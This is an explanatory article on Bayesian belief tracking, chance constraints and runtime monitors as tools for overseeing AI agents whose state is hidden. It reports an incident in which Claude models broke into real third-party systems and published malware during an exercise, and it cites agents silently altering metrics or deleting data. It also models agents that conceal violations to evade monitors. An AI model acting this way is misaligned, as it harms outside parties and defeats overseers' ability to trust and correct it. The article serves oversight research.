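# Probabilistic safety guarantees for AI oversight when the system's state is hidden

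## What the overseer sees and what it believes

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a statement that the probability of a defined failure stays below a set limit. Such guarantees come from fields where machines act on imperfect information. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car, which must keep the probability of coming too close to another car low. AI systems that work with little supervision also need such guarantees. In their case, the guarantee is for the overseer, the person or mechanism that must decide whether the AI system may continue.

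An overseer can rarely observe the fact it most needs to know, such as whether the system is still pursuing its assigned task. It forms a degree of belief about that fact from the evidence it has, some of which is poor. Any guarantee it gives is only as reliable as that evidence and the overseer's reasoning from it.

### What reaches the overseer

An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task on its own over many steps, reading files, running commands and choosing what to do next. The overseer may receive the agent's outputs (the answers and files it delivers) and a log of its tool calls (the commands it ran and their results). Many models also write reasoning text, or a "chain of thought", before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. An overseer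 with access to the model's internals can also read its activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each word. A monitor is any procedure that turns such material into a flag, a score or a risk estimate for the overseer.

An overseer with a full record of an agent's work can still miss important choices because the record is so long. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied software-engineering agents whose important choices are scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. An agent may replace exact matching with a looser test of similarity in meaning, which changes what a reported score measures. It may drop incomplete data records, so that the conclusions apply to a different population, or delete saved data while cleaning up after a session. Some of these choices may be reasonable, but the user would want to check them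 and often never learns about them.

The hidden state is everything about the AI system and its surroundings that determines whether the next action is safe but that the overseer does not directly see. It includes the system's goal and facts outside the system, such as whether the system has internet access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In four incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models got into real third-party systems. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model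 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's live database.

Anthropic had the transcripts but was still wrong about the state. The environment differed from the one its staff thought they were running, and companies that had no part in the exercise were harmed. The model's beliefs were also hidden. In its reasoning text, the model repeatedly called the network a simulation, and Anthropic's first report, in July, presented this as what the model believed. In the September assessment, the company regretted inferring Claude's beliefs from what Claude said. When separate copies of the model were shown each tool output without the preceding context, they judged that 79% of the outputs were likely to have come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in its reasoning text for about 1% of actions.

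Anthropic's investigators also used other sources of evidence, each with a weakness. Answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording. Tools that translate activations into sentences can produce false statements. The investigators also reran the model from edited points in the transcript, but a rerun cannot reproduce the original environment exactly.

Some hidden facts cannot be found in the record of a single run. Whether a response leaked another customer's data, or whether a model behaves differently when it believes someone is watching, depends on how two runs differ. Xu (2026) concludes in *The Oversight Gap* that a single transcript cannot give a monitor the information it needs to answer such questions.

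### The overseer as planner

The usual mathematical model for acting on incomplete evidence is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Åström described the general framework for systems with a discrete set of states in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). Their definition has six parts, which translate to oversight as follows.

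- S is the set of states. One state might be "pursuing the assigned task on an isolated network", another "pursuing the assigned task on the open internet".
- A is the set of actions open to the overseer: let the agent continue, ask it a question, cut its access, stop it.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the transition function, the probability that the state becomes s′ if the overseer takes action a in state s. It covers everything the AI system does between two of the overseer's decisions. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.
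- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as a flag from a monitor or a line in a log.
- O(o | s′) is the observation model, the probability of each observation o given each hidden state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward, which puts a number on useful work done and harm caused. A limit on the probability of harm, called a chance constraint, can stand beside it.

Chatterjee and colleagues add a starting belief, the probabilities that the planner assigns to the states before it has observed anything.

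Much of the difficulty of oversight comes from the observation model. The overseer learns nothing from an observation that is equally probable in every state, however reassuring it looks. Sun and colleagues built 500 such cases, each of which changes a program's documented behaviour but leaves its existing tests passing. If the overseer sees only the test results, O(pass | s′) equals 1 for both the faithful program and the altered one.

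The overseer's action can also change the probabilities, so Kaelbling and colleagues let O depend on a as well as s′. In the Anthropic investigation, for example, investigators stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at various points and asked whether the model's actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. When the investigators changed only the framing, describing the question as a private note that operators would not read, the figure was 27%.

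In oversight, the overseer is the planner. It receives the observations, holds the belief and selects the actions, and the AI system is part of what it has to estimate. Planning papers about AI usually make the AI system the planner instead, as *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) does.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) shows how to include another agent in the state. Each state pairs a physical state of the world with a model of the other agent. The model contains that agent's observation history, a function from histories to action probabilities, and a description of how the environment produces the agent's observations. A planner that instead treats the other agent's behavior as random noise in the transition function T can never learn what kind of agent it is dealing with, however long they interact, and this is the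 main thing an overseer needs to learn.

The model of the other agent can be as simple as a machine with a few internal modes, so an overseer can use the framework without settling whether an AI system has beliefs or preferences in any deeper sense. If the overseer does ascribe beliefs to the system, those may include beliefs about the overseer, which may include beliefs about the system, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that exact solutions generally cannot be computed in this case and that planners must limit the depth of nesting. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a narrower case in which the AI system has one piece of lasting private information. The human never observes this information and chooses her corrections based on a probability distribution over it.

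### The belief and its update

A belief is the overseer's probability distribution over hidden states, given everything observed so far. It assigns each state s a number b(s) between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. When there are too many states to list, as with positions in continuous space, a planner can approximate the distribution with sampled states. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) takes this approach for robots.

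Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a planner should remember the full probability distribution over states, not just the most probable state, because it has to take its own uncertainty into account. For example, a robot that is probably in the right corridor, but may well be lost, should perhaps stop and read a sign. Once the planner has computed the distribution correctly, further details about past actions and observations would add no information about the present state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

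Suppose the overseer holds belief b, takes action a and then receives observation o. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is a forecast. It takes each state the system might have been in, weighs it by its old probability, and adds up the chances of moving from there to s′. The factor O(o | s′) then corrects the forecast, raising the states that made the observation likely and lowering the others. The divisor Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of the observation. It is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities sum to 1, so one often writes the rule without it:

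b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot in a row of four squares. Square 3 is the goal, and the other three squares look alike but different from it. A command to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot west, and a robot at the end of the row stays put if it cannot move. At the start the robot is equally likely to be in each of the three ordinary squares. After one move east the forecast is 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for squares 1 to 4. The robot does not see the goal, which rules out square 3, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, when the robot again does not see the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot has learned a good deal from twice not seeing the goal, and an overseer learns in the same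 way when a monitor raises no alarm.

These probabilities match the true frequencies only because the robot's T and O are correct. An overseer of a language model cannot assume that its own T and O are correct.

An older, coarser notion of belief does not use probabilities. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) defines a belief as the set of states that the planner still considers possible. An action replaces each state in the set with all its possible successors, and an observation removes the states that would have produced a different observation. In the row of squares, the set is {1, 2, 4} at the start and remains so after each of the two moves, even though the probability of square 4 rises from a third to almost three quarters.

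If the overseer tracks only the set of possible states, nobody needs to supply probabilities, and a safety claim that holds for every state in the set needs no risk limit. But one unsafe state blocks the claim for as long as it remains in the set, however improbable it has become. With present language models, an overseer will seldom be able to rule out every unsafe state, which is the practical reason for working with probabilities.

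### One monitor and two modes

Suppose an agent stays in one of two modes throughout a run: compliant, where its actions stay within its assigned task, or violating, where they do not. Before the run, the overseer gives the violating mode a probability of 1%. A monitor then reads the transcript. It flags 80% of violating runs and 5% of compliant ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

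The two flagging percentages make up the entire observation model. The miss rate, the probability that the monitor fails to flag a system in an unsafe state, is 20%. The false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a system in a safe state, is 5%. Planning researchers have long described sensors by these two error rates. For example, *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a robot whose sensor reports mail when there is none with probability 0.05 and misses mail when it is there with probability 0.08.

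Since the mode does not change during the run, the forecasting step leaves the belief where it was and only the correction remains. After a flag:

Pr(violating | flag) = (0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0080 ÷ 0.0575 ≈ 13.9%

After silence:

Pr(violating | silence) = (0.20 × 0.01) ÷ (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0020 ÷ 0.9425 ≈ 0.21%

The same calculation in whole runs, for 10,000 of them:

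| | Flag | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Compliant | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

After a flag, the probability of a violation is only 13.9%, much lower than many people expect from a monitor that catches four violations in five. Compliant runs outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces about six false flags for every true one. The flag is still strong evidence, because it is 16 times as probable in a violating run as in a compliant one (0.80 ÷ 0.05). It raises the odds of a violation from 1:99 to 16:99. An overseer that tracked only the most probable state would miss this change, because "compliant" is the most probable state both before and after the flag.

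For serious incidents, a prior of 1% is probably far too high. After its first findings, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Because the first search looked for internet access rather than harm, its yield doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, but the results give an idea of how rare the hidden state may be. At a prior of one in a million, a flag from the monitor in the example would raise the probability of a violation to only about 16 in a million.

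The two possible beliefs, weighted by how often each arises, average back to the prior:

0.0575 × 13.9% + 0.9425 × 0.21% ≈ 0.80% + 0.20% = 1%

Under every observation model, the overseer's expected belief in a state s after an observation equals its current belief, b(s). The probability of observation o times the belief in s after o equals O(o | s) b(s), and the probabilities O(o | s) sum to 1 over all observations, so the total is b(s). The overseer therefore cannot expect an observation to increase, on average, its belief that the system is in a safe state.

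Reading the monitor also doesn't change how many runs are violating. To change that, the overseer has to act differently when the monitor flags a run than when it doesn't. If the overseer stops every flagged run, 20 violating runs in 10,000 go ahead instead of 100, but it also stops 495 runs in which nothing was wrong.

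## What a safety probability promises when the state is hidden

Somebody has to set a limit in advance that determines whether letting 20 violating runs in 10,000 go ahead is acceptable. This limit is usually a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a violation. When the state is hidden, "the probability of a violation" can be defined in more than one way. For the monitor in the running example, it is 0.2%, 0.21% or 20%, depending on the definition.

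### The chance constraint

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the method as a way to plan over time under uncertainty. It grew out of a problem at Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the planners first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game. This meant preparing for one that knew the company's plans, which did not seem to describe weather well. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but it had already failed several times, so the planners wanted a rule that would hold almost always.

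Let x be the decision, let ξ stand for everything uncertain, and let g(x, ξ) ≥ 0 mean that the outcome meets the requirement. The chance constraint is then

Pr(g(x, ξ) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted probability of failure. The planner looks for the best decision among those that satisfy it.

A worst-case guarantee requires g(x, ξ) ≥ 0 for every possible ξ. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe the chance constraint as a compromise for when meeting that requirement would be impractical or impossible. This is usually the case in oversight, since an overseer can seldom rule out every unsafe state.

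A limit on expected cost is a different requirement again, because an average does not show how often things go wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues compare a policy that pays 10,000 with probability 1%, and otherwise nothing, with a policy that pays 100 with probability 99%. The first has the higher expected payoff, 100 against 99, but pays nothing 99% of the time. Many planners attach a large penalty to a violation and then maximise the expected total. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) object that neither this method nor a cap on expected cost can guarantee a bound on the probability of a violation. The objection holds for costs in general, but if the cost is the number of violations, its expected value is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation. A cap on that expected value therefore does bound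 the probability, though the bound can be far above the actual probability.

The chance constraint does not account for the severity of a violation. Reading one file outside the assigned task and publishing malware each count as one violation. One remedy is to set a separate probability limit for each kind of failure. In an example from Ono and colleagues, the passengers of a small aircraft accept a 1% chance of missing their planned stops but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Another remedy is to limit the conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst α share of cases. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that such a limit implies the corresponding chance constraint, since the average loss in the worst cases cannot be lower than the loss at which those cases begin. A 1981 article, *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance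 constraints with models in which the planner can correct a shortfall afterwards at a cost, and judged chance constraints seriously deficient for modelling practical decisions.

### Three figures from one monitor

Suppose that silence means "proceed" and a flag means "stop". The 20 violating runs that get through can be divided by three different totals.

| Guarantee | Probability | Runs | Value |
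|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | of proceeding while the system is violating | 20 of 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Posterior | of a violation, given silence | 20 of 9,425 | 0.21% |
| Statewise | of proceeding, given a violation | 20 of 100 | 20% |

A company that wants to know how many violating runs will go undetected in a year needs the joint figure. An overseer deciding about the current run after the monitor has raised no alarm needs the posterior figure. Someone asking what would happen if the system were violating needs the statewise figure, which equals the monitor's miss rate and is the only one of these figures that does not depend on the prior.

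The joint figure is the product of the prior and the miss rate, 1% × 20% = 0.2%. The prior contributes a factor of 100 and the monitor only a factor of 5. Without the monitor, the joint figure would be 1%. If 10% of runs were violating instead of 1%, the same monitor would give a joint figure of 2% and a posterior figure of 2.3%, with the statewise figure still at 20%. An overseer with no monitor and a prior of 0.2% could report the same joint figure as the overseer in the example. A low joint probability is therefore poor evidence of effective monitoring unless the prior is reported with it and well supported.

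The joint and posterior figures are close here only because the monitor is silent in 94% of runs. The joint figure equals the posterior figure times the probability of proceeding, so an overseer can lower it by rarely letting runs proceed. If an overseer had no monitor and let one run in 100 continue, chosen at random, the joint figure would be 0.01%, but each run that continued would still have a 1% chance of being a violating run.

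This ambiguity is nearly as old as the method. Charnes and colleagues consider a planner that makes a second decision after seeing some of the uncertain quantities. Their "total probability" constraint averages over everything the planner might see (the joint reading), while their "conditional probability" constraint uses the distribution given what the planner has seen (the posterior reading).

Aviation regulators have had to decide when averaging risk is acceptable. The Wide Area Augmentation System corrects GPS signals for aircraft in the United States and supplies a bound on each position error. The true error may exceed the bound in fewer than one in 10 million approaches. According to *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012), that requirement applies to each approach, even at the worst time and place where the service is declared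 available. Extra protection for a distant aircraft cannot make up for too little protection at one airport. Engineers may average over a dangerous condition only if it is rare and random, so that nobody can predict it, measure it or link it to what users do.

Engineers call the stricter reading "specific risk". Pullen, Walter and Enge, in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, define it as the probability of unsafe conditions, assuming that every credible event that someone could have known about occurs. In practice, a fault is credible if its prior probability exceeds its share of the permitted risk. By that rule, a violating mode with a 1% prior would be credible under any limit below 1%, and an analyst would have to judge the monitor by its 20%.

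The strict reading requires wide error bounds. From 2004 to 2010, the system's bounds averaged more than five times the largest errors that its reference stations recorded. Pullen and colleagues estimate that users who accept average risk could shrink typical horizontal bounds from 15–20 metres to 6–8 metres. In AI oversight, the strict reading would stop more runs. It may still be justified, because an AI system's violating mode may be more common on some tasks than others and may last through many actions, in which case it would be neither random nor independent of what users do.

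### Proceeding only below a threshold

An overseer that works with beliefs can follow the rule of proceeding only if the probability of a violation, given everything observed so far, is at most τ. If the belief is calibrated, this rule also keeps the joint probability at or below τ.

To prove it, let p be the overseer's belief that the system is violating at the moment of decision. Since p depends on what the overseer has observed, it varies from run to run. The overseer proceeds when p ≤ τ, so the joint probability is a sum over the values q that p can take up to τ:

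Pr(proceed and violating) = Σ_{q ≤ τ} Pr(p = q) × Pr(violating given p = q)

Calibration means that among all occasions on which the belief equals q, the system is violating in a fraction q of them. The last factor is therefore q itself:

Pr(proceed and violating) = Σ_{q ≤ τ} Pr(p = q) × q

No q in the sum exceeds τ, and the probabilities Pr(p = q) add up to the probability of proceeding. Hence

Pr(proceed and violating) ≤ τ × Pr(proceed) ≤ τ

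For continuous beliefs, an integral replaces the sum. The result covers one decision per run. The permitted risks can add up over many decisions, so a risk limit for a whole run has to be divided among those decisions.

With τ = 0.5%, the overseer in the example proceeds when the monitor's silence lowers its belief to 0.21% and stops when a flag raises it to 13.9%. Its joint figure is 0.2%, well within the limit. Without the monitor, its belief would stay at 1% and it could never proceed.

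The proof requires only that whenever the overseer reports a belief q of at most τ, violations occur no more often than q. Overestimating the risk does not reduce safety, and errors in beliefs above τ do not matter because the overseer stops anyway. The proof does not cover an overseer that underestimates the risk when q is at most τ.

A calibrated belief can also be uninformative. An overseer that ignores the monitor and always reports 1% is perfectly calibrated. With τ = 2%, it would let every run continue. The joint figure would be 1%, as promised, but the statewise figure would be 100%.

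The threshold rule is stricter than the joint limit it secures. Under a joint limit of 0.5%, the overseer could let all silent runs continue, which accounts for 0.2%, and use the remaining 0.3% to let 37.5% of flagged runs continue, chosen at random. In every 10,000 runs, that would release about 216 flagged runs, 30 of them violating, and bring the total number of violating runs allowed to continue to exactly 50. Such random selection is a serious proposal in planning. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the best policy under a chance constraint may have to randomise, and that policies without randomisation can have an arbitrarily worse expected payoff. But a posterior limit rules it out here, because the overseer would know that each flagged run it released had a 13.9% probability of a violation.

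### Confidence in an estimated rate

So far we have taken the prior and the error rates as given. In practice, people estimate them from a finite number of test runs, which may mislead. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that claims about software safety can rarely be certain, and that people who make them should formally state their confidence in them. Such a statement contains two probabilities, as in "we are 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%".

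Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give a general recipe for such statements in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. They trace the idea to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which contain, for example, 90% of future cases with probability 99%. To apply the recipe to a monitor with adjustable strictness, the overseer's staff collect n runs whose true modes they know. For each setting of the monitor, they count the runs that would proceed while violating and turn that count into an upper confidence bound, a number that the true rate exceeds with probability at most δ. They then choose the most lenient setting for which the bound is below α both there and at every stricter setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate at the chosen setting is at most α.

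The proof holds if a stricter setting never lets more violating runs through and future runs come from the same distribution as the n test runs. It holds even if the monitor is poor, but the recipe then gives a setting that stops nearly every run.

The simplest upper bound in the paper adds √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n) to the observed failure rate. This formula requires about 1.5 million runs to reach "95% confident, below 0.1%", even if none of them fails. When each run either fails or does not, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial calculation instead. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of no failure in n independent runs would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995, so just under 3,000 runs without a failure are enough.

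The 5% describes the test, not the AI system. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains δ as the probability of drawing a bad calibration set, one that makes the system look safer than it is. In the running example, the true joint rate is 0.2%, so a claim of "below 0.1%" would be false. A test of 2,995 runs would still have about a 0.25% chance of containing no failures and so supporting the claim.

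When averaged over both the choice of test set and the next run, the probability of failure can be bounded only by 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%, rather than 0.1%. This is because the two-level statement sets no limit on the failure rate after a misleading test. Concluding that the rate itself has a 95% probability of being below 0.1% would require a prior over possible rates.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the failure rate. In the example, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the number of failure-free runs needed from 2,995 to 6,905. Lowering the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% at 95% confidence increases the number to almost 30,000. Nemirovski and Shapiro report the same pattern when a planner enforces a constraint on random samples instead of the full distribution. With 200 quantities to choose, a permitted failure probability of 1%, and 99% confidence,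 a standard formula gives a requirement of 285,063 samples. Raising the confidence to 99.99% would add fewer than a thousand.

### Average coverage and coverage case by case

Even a rate known exactly is an average over many runs, but the overseer has to decide about a single run. Research on conformal prediction, which uses past cases to put a reliable range around a prediction, has shown how hard it is to turn a guarantee about the average into one about a single case.

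A common version of the method fits a prediction model on one part of the past cases and measures the model's errors on the rest. It then makes the range around each new prediction wide enough to have covered, say, 95% of those errors, with a small correction for the number of cases. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the range contains the truth with probability at least 95%, however bad the model is.

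This property is called marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that it can hold overall but fail for particular groups. A doctor might give each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, if the ranges for older patients are right often enough. Conditional coverage would require a 95% chance of being right for each patient, whatever their age, history and symptoms.

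No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that if a method guarantees conditional coverage without any assumption about the distribution, its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every point whose individual probability is zero. At such a point, the past cases almost surely include no exact match for the new one. Without assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes, the method must allow for the new case being an exception, which requires an infinitely long range.

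They then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use ranges that cover 99.5% of the whole population. Even if the missed 0.5% of patients all fall in one group that makes up a tenth of the population, they are only 5% of that group. The paper's main theorem is that no method can do essentially better than this. Narrower ranges are possible if the groups are limited in advance, for instance to patients who are similar by some measure of distance. How much narrower depends on how complex the permitted groups are.

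The same reasoning applies to the silent runs in the example. Their overall violation rate is 0.21%, but all 20 violating runs might come from one kind of task that makes up a tenth of the silent runs. The rate for that task would then be 2.1%, and the rate for all other tasks would be zero. If the staff know which task to look at, they can measure its rate separately. They cannot do this for every possible group, and because long transcripts almost never repeat, they cannot measure a rate for a single transcript either.

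An overseer's posterior belief applies to the individual case only because the overseer has assumed a prior and an observation model. Without such assumptions, a guarantee is available for the average across cases. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists impossibility results for the conditional mean, which is the probability of a violation given this transcript when the outcome is coded 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

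### Limits on future beliefs

A planner can also limit what it expects to believe later. Zhitnikov and Indelman propose a constraint with two thresholds. Written in terms of danger, it is

Pr(at every step up to the horizon, the belief in an unsafe state is at most τ) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability is taken over the observations that the planner may receive. The threshold τ is the most risk that a belief may contain without counting as a violation, and ε is the highest allowed probability that the planner ends up with a belief that exceeds τ. The ordinary chance constraint limits only the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe state.

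Their example has one step and three equally likely observations. The robot's probability of being safe would be 0.1 after the first observation and 1.0 after either of the others. The average is 0.7, so the action satisfies a chance constraint that requires 0.7, even though the robot would probably be unsafe after the first observation. The constraint on beliefs, with τ = 0.3 and ε = 0, rules out the action.

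A drawback of the constraint is that adding a monitor can make an overseer fail it. In the running example with τ = 1% and ε = 0, an overseer without a monitor satisfies the constraint because its belief stays at the prior of 1%, while an overseer with the monitor fails because 5.75% of runs produce a flag, which raises its belief to 13.9%. The number of violating runs is the same in both cases, but only the overseer with the monitor can act on them. The constraint makes more sense if "unsafe" refers to harm already done, such as a robot having hit a wall, than if it refers to a hidden mode that the overseer can still act on.

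The relative strictness of the two constraints depends on ε. Over one step with ε = 0, every later belief must meet the threshold, so their average does too. If the beliefs are calibrated, the ordinary chance constraint follows. With a positive ε, calibrated beliefs guarantee only a (1 − ε)(1 − τ) probability of safety.

The comparison changes over many steps, because an ordinary chance constraint on the whole run becomes harder to satisfy as the run gets longer. If each step is independently safe with probability 99%, the probability that 50 steps in a row are all safe is 60.5%. Zhitnikov and Indelman consider this a defect, and see it as an advantage that their own constraint checks each belief against the same threshold at any horizon. An overseer may well take the opposite view, since harm does accumulate over a long run. In Zhitnikov and Indelman's simulations of collision avoidance,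 planning was much faster with their constraint than with the chance constraint, and the collision record was the same.

The follow-up, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024), sets ε to 0 and adds a check on the forecast made before each observation. The forecast is the average of the beliefs that may follow it, so if it is too dangerous, at least one of those beliefs must be too, even if the planner has not sampled the observation that leads there. A safe forecast does not ensure that all of those beliefs are safe, so the planner checks the beliefs as well. The paper states that an action counts as dangerous if the planner believes it is dangerous, so the guarantee holds for real states only as far as the beliefs are right.

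One step in the 2024 method does not carry over to AI systems. Before each update, the planner removes unsafe states from its belief, because a robot that is still operating cannot have crashed. But an AI agent can keep working normally after violating its instructions, so an overseer that removed unsafe states this way would rule out the violations it needs to track.

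## Turning observations into a running estimate of risk

Every limit discussed so far applies to a probability that a monitor has to compute fast enough to keep up with the agent. The monitor updates its risk estimate after each observation, ideally before the agent's next action takes effect.

### The exact filter

If the overseer knows the transition function T and the observation model O, Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after every observation. To get from belief to risk, the monitor also needs the state risk r(s), such as the probability of harm within the next five steps if the system is now in state s. The estimate is the average of the state risks, weighted by the belief:

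R = Σₛ b(s) r(s)

In the running example, suppose a violating agent has a 50% chance of doing harm within five steps and a compliant agent has a 0.1% chance. After a flag, the belief in the violating mode is 13.9%, so the risk is 13.9% × 50% + 86.1% × 0.1% ≈ 7.0%.

If the monitor reads the transcript after every step with the same error rates, and its errors are independent given the mode, each flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 16 and each reading without a flag multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.21. Starting from 1%, two flags raise the belief to 72.1%, while a flag followed by a reading without one leaves it at 3.3%. Independence is a strong assumption, because a monitor that misses a disguised violation once will probably miss it again.

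If the mode never changes, a long silence drives the belief that the agent is violating towards zero. But if a compliant agent has a 0.1% chance of switching to the violating mode at each step, the belief settles at about 0.027%, where the risk added by each step offsets the reduction from each silence.

### When nobody can supply a probability

The filter requires a probability for everything that can happen. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) studies systems in which some of these probabilities are missing. In one example, a plane is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. Engineers can measure how often the plane's camera misplaces the vehicle, but they have no good probabilities for what the driver will do. The model treats the driver's behaviour as a free choice, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any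 pattern of choices could produce, given the observations.

An AI agent that can hide its violations presents a similar problem. Suppose the monitor flags a violating agent 80% of the time if it acts openly and 10% of the time if it conceals what it does. After one observation without a flag, the probability of a violation is 0.21% if the agent would act openly and 0.95% if it would conceal its actions. Because nobody knows how often the agent conceals violations, a cautious monitor reports the higher figure.

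With two modes, the possible beliefs form a range, and the monitor only has to track its two ends. With more states, they form a many-sided shape, and the monitor has to track its corners, because the highest risk always occurs at one of them. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues construct a model with n pairs of states, where each pair holds 1/n of the probability and a free choice puts it in either the pair's high state or its low state. The model has 2n + 1 states but 2ⁿ corners, so 20 pairs give 41 states and more than a million beliefs to track.

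In certain models, the monitor cannot safely discard any of these beliefs, because any one of them may turn out to carry the highest risk after further observations. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe. If the next observation could only have come from a state whose probability was rounded to zero, the monitor assigns that observation zero probability, and the error in its risk estimate has no upper bound.

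Junges and colleagues avoid the explosion by not tracking beliefs at all. Their algorithm works from the whole record of observations and uses model checking, a family of methods that compute the probability of an event from a complete model of a system. After each new observation, it does the following:

1. It splits the states so that each one produces only one observation.
2. It makes a copy of the model for every step in the record, so that a path through the copies is a possible history.
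3. From each state s in the last copy, it adds a jump to an end point called "harm" with probability r(s), and to "no harm" otherwise.
4. It sends every path that contradicts the record back to the start.
5. It computes the highest probability, over all possible choices, of ever reaching "harm".

Restarting has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule. Let a be the probability that one pass through the copies matches the record and ends in harm, and c the probability that it matches and ends without harm. All other passes start again, so the probability x of eventually reaching "harm" satisfies x = a + (1 − a − c)x, which gives x = a ÷ (a + c). For a concealing agent after one silence, counting the violating mode itself as harm, a = 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0090 and c = 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so x is again 0.95%.

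The algorithm needs only one fixed choice for each state at each step, and a linear program can find these choices without listing all the combinations. Its running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the record, though its memory use grows with the record.

The experiments used 50 simulated records per task and allowed one second per new estimate. The table shows how many records each method completed. The filter in this comparison already removed beliefs that were not corners.

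| Task | States | Filter, 100 observations | Model checking, 100 | Filter, 500 | Model checking, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, simple camera | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing, camera with two internal states | 20,232 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Same, larger model | 41,820 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 11 |
| Robot with a draining battery | 90,145 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Robot avoiding another that it sees only nearby | 2,161 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |

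The difficulty of estimating risk from a record depends mainly on how many states the observations leave possible. The filter failed on almost every record of the smallest model and on none of the largest. A faster solver completed all 50 long records of the larger landing model, but only 35 long records of the model in which one robot avoids another.

If the model is correct, the estimate is never below the true risk, whatever choices the system makes. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, relax that condition. They learn the model from sample runs with visible states and give each transition probability as an interval. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals allows, which it can still compute in polynomial time. If the true model lies within the intervals, the estimate is at least as high as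 that of an ideal monitor given the true model and the same observations.

In the running example, suppose the overseer knows only that the prior is between 0.5% and 2% and the miss rate is between 10% and 30%. The risk after a silence could then be as high as 0.64%, instead of 0.21%. To apply the method to an AI agent, the overseer's staff would have to list the agent's possible states and collect runs in which they know the true state at every step.

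### Learning the estimate directly

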